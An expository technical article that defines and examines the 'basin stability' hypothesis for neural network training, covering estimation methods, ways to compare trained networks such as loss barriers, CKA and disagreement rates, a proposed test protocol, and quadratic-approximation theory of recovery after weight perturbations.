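# Basin stability in neural network training: do perturbed weights return to solutions that behave the same?

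## What the hypothesis says and what would test it

The basin stability hypothesis holds that if a trained neural network's weights are displaced and training resumes, the network usually reaches a solution that behaves as the network would have without the displacement. The term "basin stability" comes from the study of dynamical systems, where researchers apply it to power grids, rainforests and networks of oscillators. It is not an established term in machine learning. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025), which reports the closest experiments in that field, uses the term "training instability", and other work refers to robustness to noise in the weights. Nobody appears to have defended the hypothesis under this name, so it needs a definition before any result can count for or against it.

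### Weights, loss and attractors

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Its behavior depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A toy network has a few dozen weights, and a large language model has billions. Together, the weights can be treated as the coordinates of a single point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training moves that point through the space.

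The loss is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the right answers on the training data. Gradient descent, the standard training method, works out in which direction a small change of the weights would lower the loss fastest, takes a step that way, and repeats. In symbols,

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

where w(t) stands for the weights after t steps, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice each step usually relies on a small random batch of the data, and this makes the path partly random. Fine-tuning is the same procedure with a different starting point: a network that has already been through training gets some more of it, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data.

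Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, treat this update rule as a dynamical system, a rule that turns a present state into the next one. Their tiny network has one hidden layer of ten units and learns to sort iris flowers into three species from four measurements. It has 83 weights, so its training is a path through a space of 83 dimensions. Because they use the whole training set at every step, the starting weights determine the entire path.

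An attractor is a state, or a set of states, on which a system settles. For a marble in a bowl, it is the bottom. For gradient descent, the obvious candidates are the minima of the loss, where the gradient is zero and the weights stop changing. Training can also settle into a cycle. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives the example of a small transformer (the type of network behind language models), trained on its full dataset at a high learning rate, whose loss ends up oscillating with a period of two steps. When training uses random batches, the weights never quite stop moving. Much of the work in testing the hypothesis is therefore defining precisely where training ends.

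### Basin stability and how to estimate it

Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013) named the measure in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*. They ask the reader to picture a marble on a hilly track immersed in thick honey, so that the marble creeps downhill and never overshoots. A hollow's basin of attraction is the stretch of track from which the marble always ends up in that hollow. The traditional way to judge a hollow's stability is to measure how steeply the track curves at its lowest point. This curvature shows how fast the marble creeps back after a tiny nudge, but not how hard a nudge it can take before it rolls off somewhere else.

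Their model of the Amazon shows that a basin can shrink while local stability stays the same. Trees draw water from the soil and release it into the air, which brings rain, so forest can sustain itself as long as it covers enough ground. Below a critical cover, the trees die off and savanna takes over. As the climate dries, the critical cover rises and the basin of the forest state shrinks, so less deforestation is needed to turn the region into savanna. The local measure of stability doesn't change, because in this model it depends only on the rates at which trees grow and die. Similarly, the curvature of the loss around a neural network's solution may be a poor guide to how robust that solution is.

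So Menck and colleagues measure the size of the basin instead. They take a bounded region of possible states and ask what share of it belongs to the basin. In their version every state in the region counts equally, and they mention unequal weighting only as a promising extension. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, build the weighting in:

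S = ∫ 1_B(x) dμ(x)

Here x is the state just after the perturbation, and μ is a probability distribution that describes how likely different perturbations are. The function 1_B(x) equals 1 if x lies in the basin B and 0 if it doesn't. The integral adds up the probability of all the perturbations from which the system returns, so S is the chance of return.

Mapping a basin in many dimensions is hopeless, but estimating its share takes no map. One draws N perturbed states at random from μ, runs the system from each until its fate is clear, counts the M runs that came back, and takes M/N. Suppose 184 runs out of 200 come back. The estimate is 184/200 = 0.92. Each run is in effect the toss of a biased coin, so the standard error is

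√(S(1 − S)/N) = √(0.92 × 0.08 / 200) ≈ 0.019

and the true value probably lies between about 0.88 and 0.96. The formula misleads at the extremes. If all 200 runs return, it gives an error of zero, although a system that fails 1.5 percent of the time would still produce a perfect score about one time in twenty.

This formula doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, which is the method's main attraction for studying neural networks. Two hundred trials estimate the chance of return as precisely for a billion weights as for 83. But each trial is a training run, and very few people can afford 200 training runs of a large model.

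A single probability of return also doesn't show how close the system is to the edge of its basin. *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (Lundström, 2018) illustrates this with three balls, each at rest on a stand. The stands have the same shape right around the ball, so local measures rank them as equal. One of the stands has a fairly large basin, but the ball sits close to its edge, and a light push in the wrong direction sends it over. Lundström, who had used much the same fraction in earlier work on an electric generator, therefore also reports the distance to the nearest state from which the system fails to return.

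This worry gets worse in high dimensions. A random direction in a space of d dimensions has a component of only about 1/√d along any one fixed direction. For a billion weights that is roughly one part in 32,000, so random noise barely probes any particular direction. A network could return from every random push in an experiment and still leave its basin after a much shorter, targeted push. Fine-tuning pushes the weights in a targeted way because it follows a gradient.

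The estimate also assumes that we can tell which basin a point is in. *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) challenges this assumption for deep learning, arguing that every point may have others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different outcome.

### Return within a limited time

The mathematical definition gives a system unlimited time to return, but a training run has a limited number of steps. Time limits are also a problem in studies of other dynamical systems, because a trajectory usually approaches its attractor ever more slowly and never strictly reaches it. Lundström defines a small neighbourhood around the attractor in advance, counts a run as returned once it enters, and measures the fraction of runs that do so within a time limit.

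*Bounding the first exit from the basin* (Schultz, Hellmann and colleagues, 2017) describes finite-time basin stability, which uses the same integral as ordinary basin stability but counts a perturbation only if the system is back inside the chosen region by time T. The finite-time value rises towards the ordinary one as T increases, so for well-behaved systems a short experiment gives a lower bound. If 60 percent of perturbed networks have recovered after a thousand steps of retraining, the long-run share is at least about 60 percent. The other networks may recover later or not at all, and only a longer run can show which.

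The time between perturbations also matters. If the system has long enough to settle after each one, its chance of surviving n of them is about Sⁿ, so a system with S = 0.92 has only about a 43 percent chance of surviving ten. If they come too fast, the chance can be lower. Schultz and colleagues describe a damped pendulum whose basin stability is exactly one, meaning that no single push from their chosen range can dislodge it from rest, but pushes in quick succession dislodge it because their effects accumulate. Many rounds of fine-tuning might affect a network in a similar way, and a test with one perturbation per network would miss this.

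Basin stability also doesn't measure how a system behaves while it is returning. A language model that outputs gibberish for a thousand steps of retraining and then recovers counts as having fully returned. Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues (2015), in *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems*, list this among the measure's drawbacks and propose a companion measure, the share of perturbations after which the system stays within acceptable limits the whole time. van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues, in *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems*, modify basin stability itself to account for such episodes. The limitation is acceptable for the hypothesis as stated, which concerns where the network ends, but it would be less acceptable for a model that people are using while it retrains.

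### Carrying the definition over to training

Let w be the weights of a network and δ a perturbation from some chosen distribution. Let R stand for resumed training, with a given objective and a given number of steps. Let D measure how differently two networks behave, and let τ be the largest difference that still counts as "the same". The basin stability of the network is then

S = P( D(R(w + δ), R(w)) ≤ τ )

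or, in words, the probability that the perturbed network, after retraining, behaves the same as the unperturbed network does after the same retraining. "Usually" in the hypothesis means that S is high, and a fair test says beforehand how high.

A network has no single basin stability, because the result depends on five choices: the distribution of perturbations, the objective of the later training, its length, the measure of sameness, and the threshold. Banerjee (2023) makes the same point about physical systems, where the result depends on the region sampled.

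Each perturbation has a size, a direction and a point in training at which it is applied. Kwok and colleagues use two kinds. The first is random Gaussian noise, scaled to the spread of each layer's weights at the start of training so that no layer is perturbed disproportionately. The second is the gradient from a random batch of training data, rescaled to a chosen size, which pushes the network in a direction that training might well have taken by itself. One can also perturb only part of the system. Büttner, Kurths and Hellmann (2022) do this with power grids in *Ambient Forcing*. They displace the variables of a single node, leave the other nodes at their operating point, and compute a separate probability of return for each node. The natural counterpart in a neural network is to perturb one layer at a time, which could show that a model with a good overall score has one fragile layer.

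The objective matters because training on different data means a different loss, with different attractors. If the later training uses the original data, the original solution is already an attractor, so a return to it is unsurprising. If it uses other data, the original solution may no longer be an attractor. The perturbed and unperturbed copies will then both drift, and the test can show whether they drift to the same place.

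An old experiment shows how much the remaining choices matter. In *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, Kolen and Pollack trained very small networks on the exclusive-or function (the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1) from many random starting points, and recorded what share failed to learn it within 50,000 passes through the data. This is in effect a finite-time basin estimate, with "solves the problem" as the outcome. The failure rate depended heavily on the distribution of starting weights. Failures were rare with small starting weights, but the rate ran from 5 to 50 percent for weight ranges between 2 and 4.

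They then trained networks on a simpler function, "or", from a fine grid of starting weights. The grid looked smooth when coloured by the time each network took to learn the function, but the same region showed an intricate pattern when coloured by the kind of solution reached. One area contained 37 kinds of final network, with different kinds side by side at very small distances. Whether nearby starting points lead to the same result therefore depends on how sameness is measured. Kolen and Pollack sorted the solutions by the signs of their weights, and admitted in a footnote that this was a stopgap because it is extremely hard to say exactly when two solutions are equivalent.

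The choice of threshold also affects the result, though less obviously. For example, if 184 of 200 retrained image classifiers disagree with their unperturbed counterparts on fewer than 5 percent of test images, but only 90 disagree on fewer than 2 percent, basin stability is 0.92 at the first threshold and 0.45 at the second. Both figures are correct, but either means little if reported without its threshold.

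### Three things called a basin

Neural network researchers use "basin" to mean at least three different things, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

As defined above, the basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which a given training procedure ends in a given outcome. Its borders depend on the procedure as well as the loss function, so changing the learning rate or the order of the data can move them.

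Kwok and colleagues define a loss basin as a low-loss region that is linearly connected, meaning that the loss does not rise along the straight line from one network in it to another. (The height of any rise is the loss barrier.) This definition depends only on the loss, not on the training procedure. Sharing a loss basin also does not determine what the networks compute. The forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* uses the study of grokking, in which a network first memorises its examples and only much later learns the general rule, to argue against picturing each algorithm as having its own basin.

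The third kind is the capability basin, the region around a model's weights within which its scores on benchmark tests stay nearly constant. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) studies these regions and conjectures that benign fine-tuning within them preserves a model's capabilities. Researchers can find the edge of a capability basin by changing the weights and testing the model without further training.

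A network shows tolerance if its behaviour is unchanged immediately after the perturbation. It shows return if its behaviour changed and later training restored it. In the marble analogy, tolerance means the marble hardly moved in any way that matters, and return means it rolled back.

Tolerance and return do not imply each other. Heavy noise can ruin a network's outputs and retraining may then restore them, which is return without tolerance. Kwok and colleagues report that changing as little as one weight early in training can send two otherwise identical runs to different solutions. Such a small change barely affects the outputs at first, so this is tolerance without return. The hypothesis is about return, so evidence of tolerance bears on it only indirectly. If a perturbation leaves behaviour unchanged, there is nothing to restore, and the test is whether later training keeps the original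 and perturbed networks behaving the same.

### Four strengths of the hypothesis

The evidence may well support a weak reading of "behaves as the original would have" but refute a strong one.

In the weakest version of the hypothesis, only the training loss has to recover. This version passes if perturbed networks return to the loss that unperturbed networks reach after the same amount of training. It fails if they stay stuck at a higher loss despite further training. Networks can get stuck, as happened with the exclusive-or networks that never learned their task. But training is designed to lower the loss, so recovery is largely expected and gives little evidence about whether the network has returned to its old solution or found another that is just as good.

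A stronger reading requires the network to recover its behaviour on familiar inputs, meaning the training examples and new ones from the same source. The comparison has to be made input by input, because two classifiers that are each right 90 percent of the time can disagree on as many as 20 percent of the images if they get different ones wrong. A perturbed network that gives the same answers as its unperturbed counterpart, including the same mistakes, would support this reading. Equal accuracy with different mistakes would refute it, but not the weaker reading.

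A still stronger claim is that behaviour also recovers on new inputs, of a kind that the training data did not contain. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain that this needs a separate test because two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so generalise differently. For example, a network that tells cows from camels by the animal and one that does it by the grass or sand in the background may agree on every training photograph but disagree about a cow on a beach. Both can have the same training loss, so resumed training need not restore the original solution. The claim gains support if perturbed and unperturbed networks agree on inputs that an experimenter chose beforehand because different solutions would be likely to disagree on them. If the networks agree on familiar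 inputs but disagree on these, the claim is refuted. A single well-chosen set of inputs can therefore refute the claim, but support can only be partial because nobody can test all possible inputs.

The strongest reading of the hypothesis is that the weights themselves recover. If they do, the distance between the perturbed and unperturbed weights should shrink towards zero as training continues. A distance that levels off or grows would be evidence against this reading. There is good reason to expect it to fail, because a network's hidden units can swap places, along with their connections, without changing the output. Even the iris network, with ten hidden units, has 10! = 3,628,800 arrangements of the same weights that all compute the same function. A perturbed network could settle into any of these and behave exactly as the unperturbed network does, so failure on this reading would not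 count against the others.

If recovery were exact, each reading would imply the ones below it, since identical weights give identical outputs on every input. Real recovery is approximate, so these implications can fail. Two sets of weights can be close by ordinary distance and still differ along the few directions that change the outputs a great deal. It is therefore safer to test each reading separately than to infer one from another. The hypothesis as usually worded corresponds to the two middle readings, and the interesting disagreement is over new inputs.

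### The unperturbed twin

A test for return should compare the perturbed network, after retraining, with an unperturbed copy that has had the same extra training. Comparing it with a copy saved before the perturbation would mix the effect of the perturbation with the effect of the extra training, because retraining changes even an unperturbed network. Danovski and colleagues distinguish the stability of a resting state from the stability of a path. For a path, the reference keeps moving, and stability depends on whether the disturbed path stays near it or rejoins it. Most networks are far from a resting state when their training stops, so they need a test of path stability.

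Kwok and colleagues address this by training a network up to a chosen point, making two copies, perturbing one, training both for the same number of further steps, and then measuring how far apart they are. In their experiments, both copies also share all of the training noise, meaning the order of the batches, the random alterations to the training images, and the small irregularities of the hardware, so any difference at the end comes from the perturbation.

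Sharing the noise makes for a clean experiment, but it doesn't settle how large a difference counts as a failure to return. For example, two image classifiers might disagree on 4 percent of test images after one of them is perturbed. Whether that is a large difference depends on how much several unperturbed copies disagree with each other when trained from the same moment, each with its own random batch order. If they also disagree on about 4 percent, the perturbation had no more effect than reshuffling the data would have. If they disagree on only half a percent, the perturbation had an effect that training did not erase. The threshold τ should be based on this ordinary variation between runs rather than on a round number picked in advance. For a fair comparison, the perturbed copies should then run with independent noise as well.

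The two designs can give different results for the same network. Early in training, a tiny perturbation may send a network to a different solution from its twin's even when both see identical noise, so the network fails the strict test. But a new batch order may well do the same at that stage, in which case the perturbation adds nothing beyond ordinary variation. Both results are correct, because the training path can be fragile without being especially sensitive to the perturbation. Reporting only one of them can mislead readers.

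Two less demanding checks should accompany the twin. The first is to test the perturbed network before any retraining. Without this check, a good final score could mean either that the network returned to its earlier behavior or that the perturbation never changed that behavior much. The second is to train some networks from fresh random weights on the same data. Hellmann and colleagues point out that basin stability is only meaningful if a system has more than one place to end up. If networks from any starting point come to behave alike on the chosen test, a perturbed network will too, however large the perturbation. A score of 200 out of 200 would then reflect the task and the test, not the solution the network started from.

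## How to tell whether two trained networks behave the same

The definition of basin stability includes a measure D of how differently two networks behave, but does not specify how to calculate it. Researchers compare networks by their weights, by the loss between them, by their internal activity and by their outputs. A perturbed network may count as recovered by one of these measures but not by another.

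### Distance between weights

The simplest measure is the Euclidean distance between the two networks' weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. A distance of zero guarantees identical behaviour, but a larger distance is hard to interpret, partly because a network's hidden neurons can be reordered, along with their weights, without changing its behaviour.

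Consider a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies x by its weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. The output is the sum of the values the two neurons pass on. With hidden weights of 1 and −1, the first neuron handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones, so the network computes |x|. Swapping the neurons changes the hidden weights to −1 and 1, but the network still computes |x| because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Each hidden weight has changed by 2, so the distance between the two networks' weights is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8.

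Guerrero Peña, Dubail and colleagues (2022), in *Re-basin via implicit Sinkhorn differentiation*, give the general rule. Suppose a layer computes σ(Wz + b), where z is what the previous layer passes on, W holds the weights, b holds one constant per neuron, and σ acts on each neuron separately. The reordered layer computes

σ(P W Qᵀ z + P b)

where P shuffles this layer's neurons and Qᵀ undoes the shuffle of the layer before. The final output is unchanged. One can therefore search for the ordering that brings two networks closest together and measure the distance after that, although a layer of 128 neurons has so many orderings that the number runs to 216 digits.

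Even the shortest such distance doesn't determine behaviour, because direction matters too. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) studied small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. They moved a trained network in a random direction by the distance to another trained network, and its accuracy hardly changed. When they moved it up to five times as far, accuracy held for a short stretch and then dropped sharply.

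### The loss barrier

The loss barrier measures how much the loss rises on the straight line between two networks with weights w_A and w_B:

B = max over λ from 0 to 1 of [ L((1 − λ)w_A + λw_B) − (1 − λ)L(w_A) − λL(w_B) ]

At λ = 0 the first term is the loss of network A, at λ = 1 it is the loss of network B, and at λ = 0.5 it is the loss of a network whose weights are the averages of A's and B's. If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the loss peaks at 0.9 between them, the barrier is 0.8. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is near zero. As *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) notes, some researchers subtract the plain average of the two losses when calculating the barrier and others rescale the result, so barriers from different papers may not be comparable.

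Kwok and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work suggesting that curved low-loss paths may connect most or all minima, so the measure can distinguish networks only if it uses a straight line.

Neuron order can also distort this measure. Halfway between the two |x| networks, both hidden weights are zero, so the output is zero for every input. If the task is to output |x| and the loss is the mean squared error on the inputs 1 and −1, both networks have a loss of zero and the midpoint has a loss of 1. The barrier between them is therefore 1, even though they compute the same function.

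Re-basin methods reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before drawing a line between their weights. Guerrero Peña and colleagues describe three approaches: pairing neurons that respond alike to the same inputs, pairing neurons with similar weights, and alternating between alignment and retraining. Their own method replaces the discrete reordering with a smooth approximation that gradient descent can adjust.

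Entezari and colleagues conjectured that independently trained networks have almost no barrier between them once their neurons are put in matching order. The evidence for this is limited. Kiss and colleagues report that the first demonstration needed networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual. In their own experiments, networks of standard and double width still had large barriers after this reordering.

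A barrier that remains after alignment is ambiguous, because the search may have missed an ordering that would have removed it. Transformers also have symmetries other than permutations. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses other weight changes that preserve a transformer's function, and these can shrink or remove barriers that remain after reordering.

Neuron reordering should be less of a problem for basin stability, since a perturbed network and its unperturbed twin begin with their neurons in the same order. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) gives a shared early stretch of training and deliberate alignment as the two usual conditions for linear connectivity. But a large perturbation early in training could still lead to a reordered solution, so the barrier is worth calculating both with and without alignment.

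### Similarity of internal representations

Another approach is to feed the same inputs to both networks and compare the activity of their hidden neurons. The usual measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X and Y be tables of activity for a given layer in each network, with one row per input and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's average. In its simplest form,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

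where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1. It is high if inputs that produce similar activity in one network also do so in the other. Reordering the neurons doesn't affect it, so the two |x| networks score exactly 1. Kwok and colleagues use a version that converts the score into an angle.

CKA can reveal internal differences between networks that perform equally well. But two networks with a high CKA score can still produce different outputs. The score mostly reflects the strongest patterns of activity, so it is hardly affected by a weak signal that determines the output on a few unusual inputs. Later layers can also use the same activity differently. Networks with a low score may still produce the same outputs, because they can compute them in different ways.

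### Disagreement on individual inputs

The disagreement rate is the share of inputs to which two networks give different answers. Language models output a probability for every possible next word, so one can compare these probabilities instead of only the most likely word.

Comparing accuracy is much less informative than comparing answers image by image. Kiss and colleagues mixed the weights of two aligned networks in a ratio of nine to one. The mixture was 0.18 percentage points more accurate than the network with the larger share, a net gain of 18 correct answers on the 10,000 test images, but it answered differently from that network on about 120 of them.

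Disagreement between the networks' answers is the closest measure of what the hypothesis claims, but it depends on which inputs are tested. Researchers therefore also test inputs on which different solutions are likely to give different answers, such as a photo of a cow on a beach.

### Does a low barrier mean the same behaviour?

Two networks can have no loss barrier between them and still behave differently on new inputs, as a model with two weights shows. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data and the right answer is their common value. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give zero loss, and so does every point on the line between them, because the weights always add up to 1. The loss barrier is therefore zero, but on a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs −1.

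In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) call two networks mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same changes to the input. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, whose position indicated the correct class. A network could then learn to classify a photograph by the object in it or by the position of the box.

They trained networks on the photographs with boxes, then fine-tuned them on photographs without boxes. At small and medium learning rates, there was usually no barrier between the network before and after fine-tuning, and both versions relied on the box. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the fine-tuned network ignored the box. In a separate comparison of networks trained with and without boxes, they found curved low-loss paths between the two kinds but no straight ones, even after alignment.

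They then designed a fine-tuning method that creates a barrier between the old network and the new one and pushes the network to represent photographs similarly with or without boxes. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate. In both cases, 60 percent of the original training photographs had boxes, and fine-tuning used 2,500 photographs without them.

| Test photographs | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy after barrier-based fine-tuning |
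|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position that matches the class | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Matching box, but a random photograph | 83.4% | 8.75% |

The two networks look almost the same on photographs without boxes. The last row shows that the first network still follows the box when the picture contradicts it, while the second scores at about chance.

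Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two networks have a barrier between them that no symmetry removes, the networks must use different mechanisms. They support this with a result for a simplified one-layer case and with experiments. A low barrier would prove the same behaviour only if the converse also held, that networks without a barrier use the same mechanism, and they explicitly don't claim that. Low barriers and shared mechanisms mostly occurred together in their experiments, but the experiments used a box as an artificial cue, which networks learn very easily.

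*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined differences that arose without any such design among many fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early Google language model. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and, in most cases, the starting weights of the final layer. One hundred of them had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One shortcut for this task is to answer yes whenever the two sentences share their words. The shortcut fails on pairs like "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat scared the dog", and a diagnostic set is made up of such pairs.

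The convexity gap is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between two networks. It detects a rise that the ordinary barrier can miss if the loss first dips below its value at the ends. Grouping the copies by this gap gave two clusters, with low gaps inside each and higher ones between them. On ordinary test sentences, the larger cluster averaged 84.4 percent and the smaller one, with 12 copies, averaged 83.9 percent. On the diagnostic pairs, the larger cluster averaged 30.1 percent and the smaller one 9.6 percent. Random guessing would score 50 percent, so the pairs usually misled even the larger cluster.

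These clusters can also keep networks from leaving as training continues. Juneja and colleagues tracked a second set of 100 copies as they were fine-tuned to spot duplicate questions. Some networks near the border moved into the larger cluster, but those well inside either cluster moved closer to its centre. So more training on the same data did not generally bring the networks to a common solution.

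However, the link between barriers and behaviour was weaker than the two clusters suggest. Clusters built from ordinary barrier height correlated at only −0.49 with accuracy on the diagnostic pairs. Plain distance between weights predicted that accuracy well, so the barrier may not be what matters. Neuron order was probably not a problem, since a re-basin method found no reordering that improved the match. For duplicate questions, the clusters differed by only 1.2 points on the diagnostic set. Copies of RoBERTa, a model with the same architecture as BERT but longer pre-training, had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters.

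More recent work hasn't made the barrier a safer substitute for testing behaviour. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) cites both results and derives further cases in which linear connectivity fails. Kiss and colleagues provide a check on the opposite case, networks that alignment should have brought into the same basin. At 16 times the usual width, each network was about 95.0 percent accurate, and averaging the outputs of two aligned networks raised this to 95.8 percent. When both networks give the same top answer, their average gives it too, so the gain must come from images on which they disagree. They therefore disagree on at least 0.8 percent of the images, and probably on more. Accuracy still dipped near the midpoint of the line between these networks, so the barrier may not have been exactly zero.

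### Recurrent networks on longer sequences

Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state forward. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that such networks can learn qualitatively different solutions even when they have identical settings and their outputs match during training.

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied 3,400 networks trained on four tasks: remembering the last signal on each of several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing a wave of a requested frequency, and tracking a position from speed and direction. For each task, they trained 50 networks from different random weights and stopped each one soon after it reached the same low training error. To compare their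 behavior, they then doubled the length of the sequence, or the delay in the pulse task, and measured how much the error varied between networks. They also compared the networks' weights, after reordering the neurons to match as closely as possible, and how their internal activity changed over time.

Their results show that networks that are similar at one level can differ at another. On harder tasks, networks became more alike in their internal activity and in their errors on long sequences, but their weights ended up further apart. Wider networks were more alike on all three measures.

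A third factor was feature learning, or how much training changes a network's internal features instead of relying on its random initial ones. Stronger feature learning made networks' internal activity more similar but their behaviour on long sequences more varied. Huang and Rajan (2026), in an essay of the same title, suggest that such networks fit the training task so closely that they become too sensitive to changes in it. A perturbed network could match its twin internally on familiar sequences and still behave differently on longer ones.

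The spread of errors probably understates how much these networks differ, because two networks can have the same error on long sequences but make different mistakes. The networks also started from separate random weights, so they show the range of available solutions, not where a perturbed network would end up. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) suggests that this range is wider than ordinary training reveals. Its method penalises each new network for activity that can be predicted from the activity of earlier networks. These networks solved the same tasks with different internal dynamics, and some did better under difficult, unfamiliar conditions.

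### A defensible protocol

A test of the hypothesis should mainly measure disagreement between the two networks on individual inputs, using one set of familiar inputs and one of diagnostic inputs. The diagnostic set could contain, for example, pairs of sentences with the same words or sequences twice the usual length.

If two networks give the same answers but the barrier between them is high after alignment, or their CKA is unusually low, the test inputs may not have revealed a difference, and the experimenter should look for better ones. Distance between weights matters mainly for the strongest version of the hypothesis, that the weights themselves return to their values before the perturbation.

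An experimenter could base the threshold τ on ordinary variation between runs by training, say, ten unperturbed copies from the moment of the perturbation, each with its own training noise. If 95 percent of the 45 pairs of copies disagree on no more than 3.8 percent of the inputs, τ is 3.8 percent. The experimenter then trains the perturbed copies, also with independent noise, and compares each with an unperturbed one. With this threshold, a perturbation that has no effect gives a basin stability of about 0.95 rather than 1, so 0.95 is the baseline for the results. CKA and the barrier need similar baselines, since a CKA of 0.9 could be high for one layer and low for another.

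Each set of inputs needs its own threshold. In the larger cluster of sentence-judging networks that Juneja and colleagues studied, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 points on ordinary sentences and 11 points on the diagnostic pairs. A threshold based on ordinary sentences would therefore fail many unperturbed networks on the diagnostic pairs. A threshold wide enough for the diagnostic pairs could miss a modest effect of the perturbation, and detecting such an effect requires running more copies.

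A single threshold is also unreliable if ordinary runs fall into clusters. If 12 networks out of 100 are in the smaller cluster, about 21 percent of all pairs contain one network from each. A threshold that accepts 95 percent of pairs would have to accept most of these mixed pairs, so a perturbation that switched a network from one strategy to the other could count as a return to the same behavior. Comparing how often perturbed and unperturbed copies end up in each cluster works better. This takes more than ten copies, since ten would all miss the smaller cluster about 28 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for thirty.

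## Theory of what training restores near a solution

A trained network is at or near a minimum of the loss. After a small change to the weights, the shape of the loss around that minimum largely determines how much of the change further training undoes. The simplest theory treats the loss as a bowl that is steeper in some directions than in others.

### Return in the quadratic approximation

Let w* be weights at which the loss has a minimum. The gradient is zero there, so nearby the loss depends mainly on its second derivatives, which form a matrix called the Hessian. Its eigenvectors are a set of perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along one of them. If uᵢ is the displacement along direction i and cᵢ is the curvature, then

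L ≈ L(w*) + ½(c₁u₁² + c₂u₂² + …)

The slope along direction i is cᵢuᵢ, so one step of gradient descent with step size η turns uᵢ into

uᵢ − ηcᵢuᵢ = (1 − ηcᵢ)uᵢ

Each direction therefore recovers at its own speed. With a step size of 0.1, four curvatures give four different outcomes:

| Curvature | Factor per step | Effect on the displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | Halves at every step |
| 0.001 | 0.9999 | About 90% is left after 1,000 steps |
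| 0 | 1 | Never changes |
| 25 | −1.5 | Changes sign and grows by half at every step |

A displacement shrinks only if its factor is between −1 and 1, so the curvature must be between 0 and 2/η. The upper limit is the linear stability condition. At this step size the limit is 20, and the last displacement grows because its curvature is above that.

The loss recovers much faster than the weights. Suppose a perturbation moves the weights by 1 along both the direction with curvature 5 and the direction with curvature 0.001. The loss rises by about 2.5. Ten steps later it is 0.0005 above the minimum, but the distance from w* has fallen only from 1.41 to 1.00. Reducing the remaining displacement to 1 percent of its size takes about 46,000 steps. Judging by the training loss, we would conclude that the network had fully recovered long before then.

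Trained networks have many directions like the slow one. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Sagun, Bottou and LeCun, 2016) found that most curvatures cluster around zero and a few are much larger. *Theory of Deep Learning II* (Liao and Poggio, 2017) explains the near-zero curvatures with a counting argument. Fitting N numbers exactly puts N equations on K weights, so if any solution exists, the solutions form a set of dimension at least K − N. For 188,810 weights and 50,000 numbers, that is at least 138,810 dimensions. The argument is rigorous only for networks built from polynomials, though the paper found that such networks perform much like ordinary ones.

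Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, solve the case of a network with a single linear layer, for which the quadratic form is exact. Training never changes the weights along directions with zero curvature, which they call the frozen subspace. With twice as many weights as training examples, half of all directions are frozen. The random inputs in their model have the same variance in every direction, so every direction matters equally for new inputs. After a random displacement of the weights, even unlimited retraining therefore removes on average only half of the squared difference in output on new inputs.

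### A flat direction that doesn't affect behaviour

Moving the weights along some flat directions does not change what a network computes. Consider the product model f(x) = abx, which has two weights and should output x. Any pair with ab = 1 gives the correct output for every x. With x = 1 as the only training example, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Suppose training has reached (1, 1) and a perturbation moves the weights to (1.2, 1.1). Their product is then 1.32, so every output is 32 percent too large.

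The end point is easiest to find for gradient flow, the smooth path that gradient descent follows as the step size goes to zero. With r = ab − 1 for the error,

da/dt = −rb and db/dt = −ra

The rate of change of a² is 2a × da/dt = −2rab, and b² has the same rate, so a² − b² never changes. Just after the perturbation it is 1.44 − 1.21 = 0.23, and it must still be 0.23 once ab is back to 1. The only positive weights that meet both conditions are about (1.059, 0.944).

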